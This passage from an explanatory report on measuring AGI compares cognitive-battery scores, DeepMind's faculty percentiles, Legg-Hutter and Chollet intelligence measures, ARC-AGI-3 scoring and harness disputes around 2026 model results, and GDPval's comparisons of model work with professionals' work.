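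Fourati also argues that the stricter scores agree better with difficult benchmarks. GPT-5 got between 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to its stricter score of 24 than to its arithmetic mean of 58. GPT-4 got about 6 percent on a hard reasoning benchmark, close to its stricter score of 7. This is weak support, because benchmark designers choose the difficulty, and easier puzzles would have given GPT-5 a score near 58 and made the arithmetic mean look right.

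A better argument for a strict mean is that it rises sharply when a serious weakness is repaired. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 whose memory storage score rises from 0 to 30 out of 100 while its other scores stay the same. (The chart labels it "GPT-6?", but it is unrelated to GPT-6 Astra, which came out later.) On the current domain scores, this change would raise the arithmetic mean only from 57 to 60, but the geometric mean from 0 to 54. If lack of memory is the main thing holding these systems back, the larger jump describes the improvement better.

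Strict averages become less convincing when Fourati applies them inside each domain. GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70 to 19, or to 5 if all its parts count equally. Its hearing score falls from 60 to nearly 0 because the model failed the tests of speech sounds, rhythm and music. Under this rule, a person who can't tell which of two notes is higher would score zero for hearing and therefore zero overall. So would a deaf professor, which most people would see as a fault in the rule.

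The formulas treat all the domains alike, but losing one's hearing limits a person very differently from losing the ability to form new memories. A more direct approach would be to set a minimum score for the few abilities that a system can't do without, though people could dispute the choice of abilities in a way that they couldn't dispute an exponent of −1.

### DeepMind's ten percentiles

Burnell and colleagues' framework has eight basic faculties and two that combine them, and they keep the ten results separate. The framework also draws on brain imaging, laboratory experiments and studies of patients, so it depends less on differences between people than CHC theory does.

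| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters while still noticing the unexpected |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience, study or instruction |
| Memory | Keeping track of information, including remembering to do something later and discarding what is out of date |
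| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Knowing about one's own thinking and controlling it |
| Executive functions | Planning, holding back an impulse, switching between ideas |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions in a particular field |
| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately |

Testers would first run the system on private tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score, and should include some that people find easy and machines find hard. They would then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and work out the system's percentile for each faculty.

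This postpones the aggregation problem without removing it, since each faculty has many tasks and someone has to combine them. Burnell and colleagues suggest either adding the results together or using item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker at the same time. In its simplest form, a person of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

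*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*)).

In the Rasch model, a person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly, and a person whose ability is one unit higher has a 73 percent chance. Testers can use the model to compare people who answered different questions, but it assumes that a question is equally difficult for everyone of the same ability. The framework deliberately includes tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, which violate that assumption, so testers would have to check whether one scale could fit both people and machines.

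Burnell and colleagues want testers to report how uncertain each result is. One source of uncertainty is construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For example, if a system can look up historical dates on the internet, a history quiz measures how well it searches and provides little evidence about its memory.

The paper charts the cognitive profiles of three hypothetical systems against hypothetical human scores. One system falls below the human median in some faculties, another is above the median in all ten, and the third outscores everyone in the sample in every faculty. Most people wouldn't match the second profile. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. They are related, so the real share would be much higher, though still well below half. Burnell and colleagues say that a system with the second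 profile matches the cognitive capabilities of at least half of the sample and is likely to do well in many real situations.

A real profile would require tests that did not exist in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. DeepMind accompanied the framework with a competition on Kaggle, a platform for data science contests. The news digest AGI/ASI Frontiers (2026) describes the competition as a $200,000 evaluation hackathon. Good entries would help with the first stage of the procedure. But calculating percentiles also requires a large, representative group of people to take the same tests, and recruiting that group is probably the slower and more expensive part.

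### How the two approaches compare

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Includes speed and school subjects; leaves out movement | Includes attention, metacognition and control of movement; measures speed separately |
| Human baseline | A well-educated adult, mostly through existing exams and benchmarks | A new representative sample of adults with upper secondary education |
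| Test items | Examples and datasets, many of them public | Private, with an outside audit |
| Scoring rule | Sum of ten equally weighted domains | Ten separate percentiles |
| Threshold | 100 | None |
| Published results | GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Hypothetical systems only |

Burnell and colleagues criticise existing measures, including the AGI score, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. The criticism of coverage is only partly fair. Hendrycks and colleagues have no domain for attention or metacognition, but their penalty for invented facts tests one part of metacognition, knowing what one doesn't know. They also test social skills across several domains, for instance by asking whether a shopper would know that a sealed can contains mouldy crisps.

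The criticism of the human comparisons is stronger. An accuracy of 80 percent on a benchmark is a human standard only if someone has measured how people perform on it. Some of the pass marks come from human results, such as 86 percent on a set of logic problems, but many are round numbers.

The two approaches could disagree about whether an assistant has a memory if it saves notes about its user in a file and reads them at the start of each session. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools for their memory tests, so a strict grader might count the file as an external tool and give the assistant zero. Burnell and colleagues would test the assistant with its built-in tools, because they care how well a system keeps track of information, not how it does so. They would also let the human comparison group use the same kinds of tool. Most adults with a notebook can remember a list of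 20 words for two days, so the assistant could answer every question correctly and still not beat many of them.

The DeepMind framework is the better plan for measurement. It would be harder to game, and a percentile from a proper sample has a clear meaning, whereas a point on the AGI score might reflect anything from knowledge of calculus to a quick reaction. But the AGI score already exists, so people could use it in 2025, without waiting for a survey of thousands of adults, to find out that a model with full marks in mathematics couldn't remember a phone number from one session to the next.

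### Abilities that don't fit the human map

Both approaches start from human abilities, but Burnell and colleagues think it likely that parts of human cognition won't matter for AI and that AI systems will have processes people lack. Some cars already sense distance with laser pulses (LiDAR), and some models generate images directly. The researchers describe the ten faculties as a starting point that later versions will extend.

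Burnell and colleagues have already made one such extension. People can take in writing only by seeing or touching it, but a language model receives text directly, as fragments called tokens. The researchers therefore treat text perception as a separate kind of perception with its own weaknesses, such as trouble counting the letters in a word. They suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page.

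Hendrycks and colleagues respond mainly by limiting what they claim. Their score measures how much of a well-educated adult's ability a system has, so a system earns no extra points for exceeding it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get full marks for working memory in text because the tests use short lists, although GPT-5 can handle much longer documents. The researchers define separate categories for machine abilities that matter in other ways, such as a "Cyberwarfare AI" that could carry out sophisticated attacks on power grids or financial systems, and a "Pandemic AI" that could create a new pathogen able to cause a pandemic. They say that strategically important kinds of AI may arrive before AGI, so a low AGI score is no evidence that a system is safe.

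Categories based on human abilities can also misdescribe an ability that machines do have. Psychologists group speech, rhythm and music under hearing because people who do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others. GPT-5 got full marks for recognising speech and none for rhythm or musical judgement, a combination that would be very unusual in a person. Someone who saw only its total of 6 out of 10 for hearing might wrongly expect it to be fairly good at all of them. Publishing the narrow results, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, avoids most of this confusion, but it makes the ten domain names less useful for predicting how a system will do on an untested task. The individual tests may also measure different things in a machine and in a person.

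Burnell and colleagues have good theoretical reasons to expect that each faculty matters in practice. For example, they think a system that can't plan will struggle with long projects, but they say researchers still need to demonstrate such links. Researchers could test this one by giving a few dozen systems both the planning tests and real projects lasting several days, then checking whether the systems with low planning scores are the ones that fail to finish. If they aren't, planning as psychologists define it may be the wrong category for describing machines.

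## Tests of learning unfamiliar tasks

A system can score well on a battery of cognitive tests because it learns quickly or because its developers gave it an enormous amount of practice, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. Some researchers therefore think that such tests measure the wrong thing. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire skills, and consider the skills a system already has only indirect evidence of it. An adult who learned Finnish in a year has given better evidence of a talent for languages than a native speaker whose Finnish is far better. A test based on this view needs tasks that are new to whoever takes it.

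### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter put the idea into mathematics in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they measure it with the formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

Here π is the agent, the person or program that chooses actions. An environment μ is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze with food at the end. E contains every environment a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments make up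 most of the total.

The agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in, so to do well across many of them it has to work out the rules from experience. It loses reward while it learns, so the measure favours fast learners.

Some weighting is necessary because, by the no-free-lunch theorems, all agents do equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same. Legg and Hutter justify their weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. A drawback of the weighting is that an agent's performance in a hospital would count for almost nothing, because a hospital would take a very long program to simulate.

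Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method can find the shortest program for a job. A tester would have to know which shorter programs never finish running. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a longer calculation gets closer to the true value but the tester never knows how close. They approximated it by generating programs at random, using each one as an environment and averaging an agent's rewards. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so the average gives each environment roughly the right weight without anyone having to compute K.

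The result also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language of the simulations. Suppose only three environments exist and their shortest programs have different lengths in two languages.

| Environment | Bits in language 1 | Bits in language 2 | Specialist's reward | All-rounder's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Card game | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
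| Market | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The specialist scores 0.5 in language 1 and 0.125 in language 2, while the all-rounder scores about 0.44 in both, so the ranking reverses. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between them, but that number can be large, and each bit of difference doubles or halves a weight.

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a more practical version in 2010, which they called an anytime test. They replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 (2^10) steps has a complexity of 20 + 10 = 30. A tester can compute this measure because they can rule out any program that exceeds its budget of steps. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also chose environments in which random behaviour earns an average reward of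 zero.

The anytime test starts with very simple environments and little time. The tester moves to more complex environments if the agent does well and to simpler ones if it does badly. The tester can stop at any time and use the current estimate, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. In principle, the procedure suits both a chimpanzee and a very fast computer. But when the two researchers and their colleagues tried a simplified version in 2011, people scored about the same as Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm. Nobody thinks Q-learning is as intelligent as a person, so the simple random environments evidently gave people little chance to use the abilities that Q-learning lacks.

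### Skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, took a different approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what the system knows before it starts, including anything a programmer built in. Experience is the practice or data it gets with the task. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what that experience covers. Leaving out some further weights, for tasks on which the system reaches a required level of skill,

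intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)].

Suppose two systems reach the same standard in a new card game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. Both start with 2 units of prior knowledge, but one needs 10 units of practice and the other 1,000. The first scores 0.05 (0.6 ÷ 12) and the second about 0.0006, although both would get the same mark on an ordinary test of skill.

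Chollet limited the range to tasks that people can learn, so his definition has a human reference point, unlike Legg and Hutter's. But he defined priors, experience and difficulty using the same kind of program length they used, which nobody can compute. His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now ARC-AGI-1), holds these quantities roughly constant instead of calculating them. Its puzzles require only priors that nearly everyone has, provide very little experience, and each follow a different rule.

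### From puzzles to games

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, each up to 30 cells by 30. In one public puzzle, the input grids contain green lines on a black background, and some of the lines form closed loops. In the output grids, the cells inside the loops have turned yellow. The test-taker sees a new input grid and must produce the complete output. The puzzle requires a concept of inside and outside but no words or facts. Chollet calls such basic concepts Core Knowledge, a term from developmental psychology that also covers objects, simple physics and the recognition that some things act with a purpose.

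He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the benchmark and competitions on it. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes all three versions.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Infer a rule from example grids | Infer several interacting rules | Play a game without instructions |
| Source of experience | A few examples | A few examples | The player's own moves |
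| Typical human time | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 7.4 minutes per attempt |
| Score | Share of puzzles solved | Share of puzzles solved | Efficiency compared with people |

In the first two versions, the test-taker receives all the relevant information at the start. In ARC-AGI-3 it has to find the information, including the goal, by acting. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. New players see a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and have a few keys to press. They have to discover which cells move in response, how fights with the guards work and what completes the level. Later levels combine these discoveries. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

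The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that random play would rarely win a level, usually setting the limit at once in 10,000 tries. The first level of another game, ls20, is deliberately easy, and random moves win it once in 355 tries.

There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for competitions. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. The semi-private games still carry some risk of leaking, because they pass through the servers of the companies whose models are being tested.

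### Scoring by actions

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by the number of moves a player makes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, the level score is

*S* = min(1.15, *h* ÷ *a*)².

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 percent. The limit of 1.15 stops a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the result. The paper gives the maximum level score as 115 percent, although its formula allows about 132. Later levels carry more weight, as in this invented five-level game.

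| Level | Weight | Human baseline | System's actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Unfinished | 0% |

The weighted scores add up to 550, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives about 37 percent for the game. Missing the last level limits the system to 10/15, or 67 percent, however efficiently it plays. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

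This rule penalises a system that succeeds by trying everything. In an earlier preview with six games, the organisers ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), an agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game. Both leading entries searched for a win by exploring as many moves as they could. ARC Prize now stops a run once the system has taken five times the human number of actions on a level.

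The score does not count internal computation, however, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. A system that has worked out the rules can compare thousands of plans before making one move, which no person can do. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game a system needs, but not how much computing it needs to use that experience.

To set the human baseline, ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that "humans can solve 100 percent of the games" therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. Chollet wrote in a forum comment after the launch that between two and eight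 people had solved each game, most often five or more.

ARC Prize sets the baseline for a level at the median number of actions among people who finished it, which excludes everyone who got stuck. (With four or five finishers, it uses the third-best result.) At launch, the baseline was the second-best result, a stricter standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the scoring rule itself leads to an average well below 100, since people who fail to finish lose points and half the finishers take more actions than the median.

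### The scores since March 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives lower scores for the next models, 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. Six months later, a system scored almost 100 percent.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
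| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | — |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Before late July | 1.5% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Before late July | 7.8% | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December | 81.2% | — |

The early figures aren't perfectly comparable. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, testers changed the standard instructions to invite models to carry useful notes forward, but didn't retest the six earlier models because it would have cost about $40,000. Still, the change of wording can hardly explain the later jumps. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) also reports that the model completed five public games that no model had beaten.

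The newest results come from press reports. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model to reach 100 percent. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Astra scored lower on the standard harness and that Claude Fable 5.2 led in December. Google's Gemini 4 Argon showed a similar gap, scoring 49.8 percent on the standard harness and 97.5 percent with an adapter.

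### The two Astra results

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the same semi-private games with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra played through the same minimal interface as every other company's models and decided what to write in the notes it carried from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness used two of OpenAI's features. One preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and the other, compaction, condenses a long conversation so the model can keep using its earlier work.

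*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, gives the model's score and cost at each reasoning setting. The setting controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
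| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the adapter, the reasoning setting hardly matters. Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. This suggests that much of the gain came from better access to the game's history, since a model that does little reasoning has little reasoning to preserve. That is only a guess, because ARC Prize didn't report the effect of each feature separately. Oddly, Astra did better on the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little.

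Astra was also more efficient with the adapter. On games it solved at the same reasoning setting with both harnesses, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster. At the maximum reasoning setting with the adapter, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games.

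The 99.9 percent run cost about $342 per game, compared with about $13, before bonuses, for each game a person attempted.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7 percent with 7.8 percent, which is still an eightfold increase.

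### Testing a model or a system

OpenAI had complained in July that the standard harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so about 40 frames would fill that space. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and turned on compaction, as it does in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

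According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoided company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It also had good reason to distrust elaborate harnesses, because a harness can contain its designers' ideas about how to play, and the score then partly measures the designers' intelligence. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6 while looking at three public games. It raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of another game, TR87, but the score on BP35 stayed at 0. At launch ARC Prize even said that its official results used no harness, although some software always has to show the model the game and pass on its moves.

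Unlike the Duke harness, the adapter contains no strategy for the games. It only helps the model keep what it has already worked out. The human testers could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, so in this respect the adapter makes the comparison with people fairer. TNW notes that it uses documented features that any OpenAI customer can call, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes it as inaccessible to rival developers. Google's model has since been run with an adapter too.

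The adapter result is better for judging whether an AI can learn these games as efficiently as people, because that question is about a whole system, which is what Burnell and colleagues want tested. The standard result is better for comparing models, and it also shows how well each one selects what to write down. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, and it now publishes both scores with labels.

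Tools further complicate the comparison with humans. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which it could write and run code. For tu93, it wrote one program to solve the maze, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols, then checked the programs' predictions against the game. The human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these runs as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

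Self-reported scores deserve more caution. Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, says its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16 to 99.95 percent. The lower figure comes from the semi-private games, which outside developers don't have, so the higher one presumably comes from the easier public set. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists unverified perfect scores on the public games. ARC Prize also released a program that gets 100 percent on those games by replaying people's moves.

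### What a perfect score leaves open

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that saturating the benchmark wouldn't be proof of AGI. When Astra came close to saturating it, ARC Prize said it wasn't claiming the model was AGI, but its president, Greg Kamradt, called the result a meaningful step change.

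This is consistent with the original standard, because the definition includes the word "any", which a narrow test can't support. The games are small and fully predictable, and each level has a definite end. A person learning to run a restaurant has to deal with customers who change their minds, mistakes that surface weeks later, and conflicting goals. A game also takes only minutes, so it gives no evidence about skills that take people months to build. Astra could play every game well and still be slow to learn a job like running a restaurant.

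These tests are better at showing that a system falls short of AGI than at showing that it has reached it. Systems that scored below 1 percent on games ordinary people could finish clearly did not meet ARC Prize's definition of AGI. The foundation describes its benchmarks as measures of the remaining gap between AI and human-level AGI, and replaces each one as the gap it measures closes. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas.

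The designers replace each ARC test with a harder one, so the series can measure progress but cannot certify that a system is AGI. An AI system's failure on the latest test is also weak evidence of how far away AGI is, because the designers select tasks that current systems fail.

### Real learning or practice with the format

A high score can come from general learning ability or from long practice with the type of task. If someone has done thousands of crosswords, her speed at solving a new one is poor evidence that she would learn chess quickly. Chollet's formula correctly counts this practice as experience. But companies don't publish how many similar tasks their models trained on, so outsiders can't calculate that part of the formula.

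**ARC-AGI-1.** *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that scores stayed below 20 percent until 2024, even though language models had grown enormously. In the 2024 competition, an entry scored 53.5 percent using test-time training, in which a model adjusts itself to the puzzles before answering. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 then made rapid progress, and Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5 percent in July 2026. Models that don't reason step by step still did poorly in March 2026. Memory of published puzzles should have helped those models too, so their low scores are good evidence that reasoning about new problems had improved. The same kind of reasoning also made models much more useful for programming.

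But a system doesn't need broad ability to do fairly well on ARC-AGI-1. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model that trained for an hour and a half only on these puzzles, without seeing the answers to the test items. It scored 44 percent on the public evaluation set and 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde says every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. The model learned efficiently in the sense that it had only about 1,000 puzzles to learn from, but it could do nothing except solve them.

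The evidence that models have practised is more direct for ARC-AGI-2. Language models receive its puzzles as grids of digits, each standing for a colour. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model named the right colours in its reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither the colour code nor ARC-AGI. The model's training must have included this type of puzzle. That doesn't show that it included the test items, but practice on similar puzzles may have been enough. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with both puzzle benchmarks, intentionally or not.

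The competition results fit that explanation. The winning score rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026, when four teams passed 85. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the winning team's press release, says the team's system used open-source AI and had no internet access. The puzzles in the final test were private, so the system had to infer their rules. But its developers built it for this contest, and its success shows that a team can reach 91 percent without building an AGI.

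The models that had made such progress on ARC-AGI-2 scored below 1 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 games at launch. Their skill with puzzles had evidently not carried over, though OpenAI's complaint about the harness suggests that poor memory explains part of the failure. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes the failure more to perception than to planning, since people see a picture where a model may get only a grid of numbers. The jump on TR87 suggests that perception is not a general barrier, because the same model succeeded on that game with the same input.

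The case that Astra really learned is stronger for these games than it was for the puzzles. It had to discover the rules of private games that differ by design from the public ones, and it did so in very few moves. Its notes also don't look like a memorised solution. In one game, it recorded the lengths of several mechanisms and planned a sequence of changes to them, using a compact notation it made up as it went along.

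Astra may still have practised on games of the same kind. Developers had 25 public examples from March and could have generated many more. ARC Prize says only that it discounts such preparation as far as possible. The competition also shows how much specialised preparation can achieve. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won with 72.56 percent on the games using a system that runs offline, after winning the 2025 preview with 12.58 percent under different rules.

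Results on other tests don't settle whether Astra's leap on ARC-AGI-3 came from a large improvement in learning ability. According to TNW, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same score on its general index as the model it replaced, with gains on long office tasks and losses on scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. A large improvement in learning ability would be expected to produce wider gains. But most ordinary benchmarks test knowledge and existing skills, so they could easily miss such an improvement.

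The most likely explanation is that Astra learned the rules of each game while playing it and was also well prepared to learn games of this type. To find out how much the preparation helped, a tester could put the same hidden rules into a form that looks nothing like a coloured grid, such as an imaginary office where the system sends typed requests and has to find out what each clerk will do. If Astra needed no more attempts than people to learn those rules, practice with grid games would be a poor explanation of its score. The test would work best the first time, before any developer had seen it.

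## Measures based on paid work

A system that quickly learns unfamiliar games may still be of little use to an employer. Some researchers therefore test AI on the work people do for a living. Employers and clients have already decided which tasks are worth paying for, so the researchers don't need a theory of intelligence to choose the tasks.

The best-known definition of AGI in these terms is the one in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". (The principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).)

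Nils Nilsson had proposed something similar in 2005. He wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his proposal to measure progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines can do acceptably. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include computer programmer, financial examiner, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so a system without a body would fail much of the test.

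### Turning the words into numbers

Whether a system can do "most" paid work depends on what the tester counts. In an economy with three occupations, a system that can do only one of them covers a minority of occupations, but it could cover most jobs if most people work in that occupation.

| Occupation | Workers | Annual wage | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 50 | $30,000 | $1.5 million |
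| Receptionist | 30 | $40,000 | $1.2 million |
| Programmer | 20 | $150,000 | $3.0 million |

The system can do a third of the occupations, which employ 20 percent of the workers but account for 53 percent of the wages. It therefore does "most" of the work only if the tester measures work by wages.

"Economically valuable" could refer to wages, the price a client pays or a sector's contribution to national output. A reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft uses a profit threshold instead. The system being tested can also change prices. If it can translate documents for almost nothing, translation will soon make up a smaller share of all paid work, and the system's own success will lower its score. Testers can avoid this by using the list of jobs and wages from a particular date.

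"Outperform" is stricter than Nilsson's "acceptably". A system could be an acceptable accountant, lawyer and copywriter without being better than the people who do those jobs. For licensed occupations, Mila Staneva, writing for the OECD, suggests using the pass mark of the licensing exam to judge whether a machine has the minimum skills a new worker needs. Testers also have to decide whether being faster or cheaper counts as outperforming, and whether a system is "highly autonomous" if somebody has to check everything it produces.

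The McKinsey Global Institute's estimates rely on experts' ratings of what machines can do, but three newer instruments have AI systems attempt the work.

### GDPval and the professional's verdict

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models' work with professionals' in 44 mainly digital occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year. These are the digital occupations with the highest total wages in each of the nine sectors that individually contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60 percent of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. As much as 40 percent of an occupation's work may therefore be non-digital, and GDPval doesn't test that part.

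Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published results use a subset of 220.

Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the two pieces of work without being told which was the model's, though they could sometimes guess because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison took more than an hour. For each task, every model produced three pieces of work, and three people graded each one.

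In October 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. It was strongest on presentation, and GPT-5 on accuracy. OpenAI has since reported higher scores for later models, including GPT-5.2, which won or tied about 71 percent of comparisons in December 2025. The graders agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time, so small differences between models may reflect the graders' tastes.

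A win rate doesn't directly give the value of a model to an employer, because someone has to check the work and redo what is unsatisfactory. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the expected time as

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*,

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* is the time an expert takes to review the result, *w* is the model's win rate and *H* is the time the expert would take to do the whole task. On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 needed only about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39 percent, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes.

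GPT-5 was therefore 90 times as fast as the expert at producing a result, but using it made the expert only 1.12 times as fast. GPT-4o, which won 12.5 percent of the time, would have slowed the expert down. On these figures, a model starts to save time at a win rate of about 28 percent. The estimate somewhat understates the time saved, since it assumes that an expert who rejects a result starts over. It also ignores the harm from disastrous mistakes. Graders rated about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing entries as catastrophic, a category that includes giving the wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer.

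### Complete projects from freelancers

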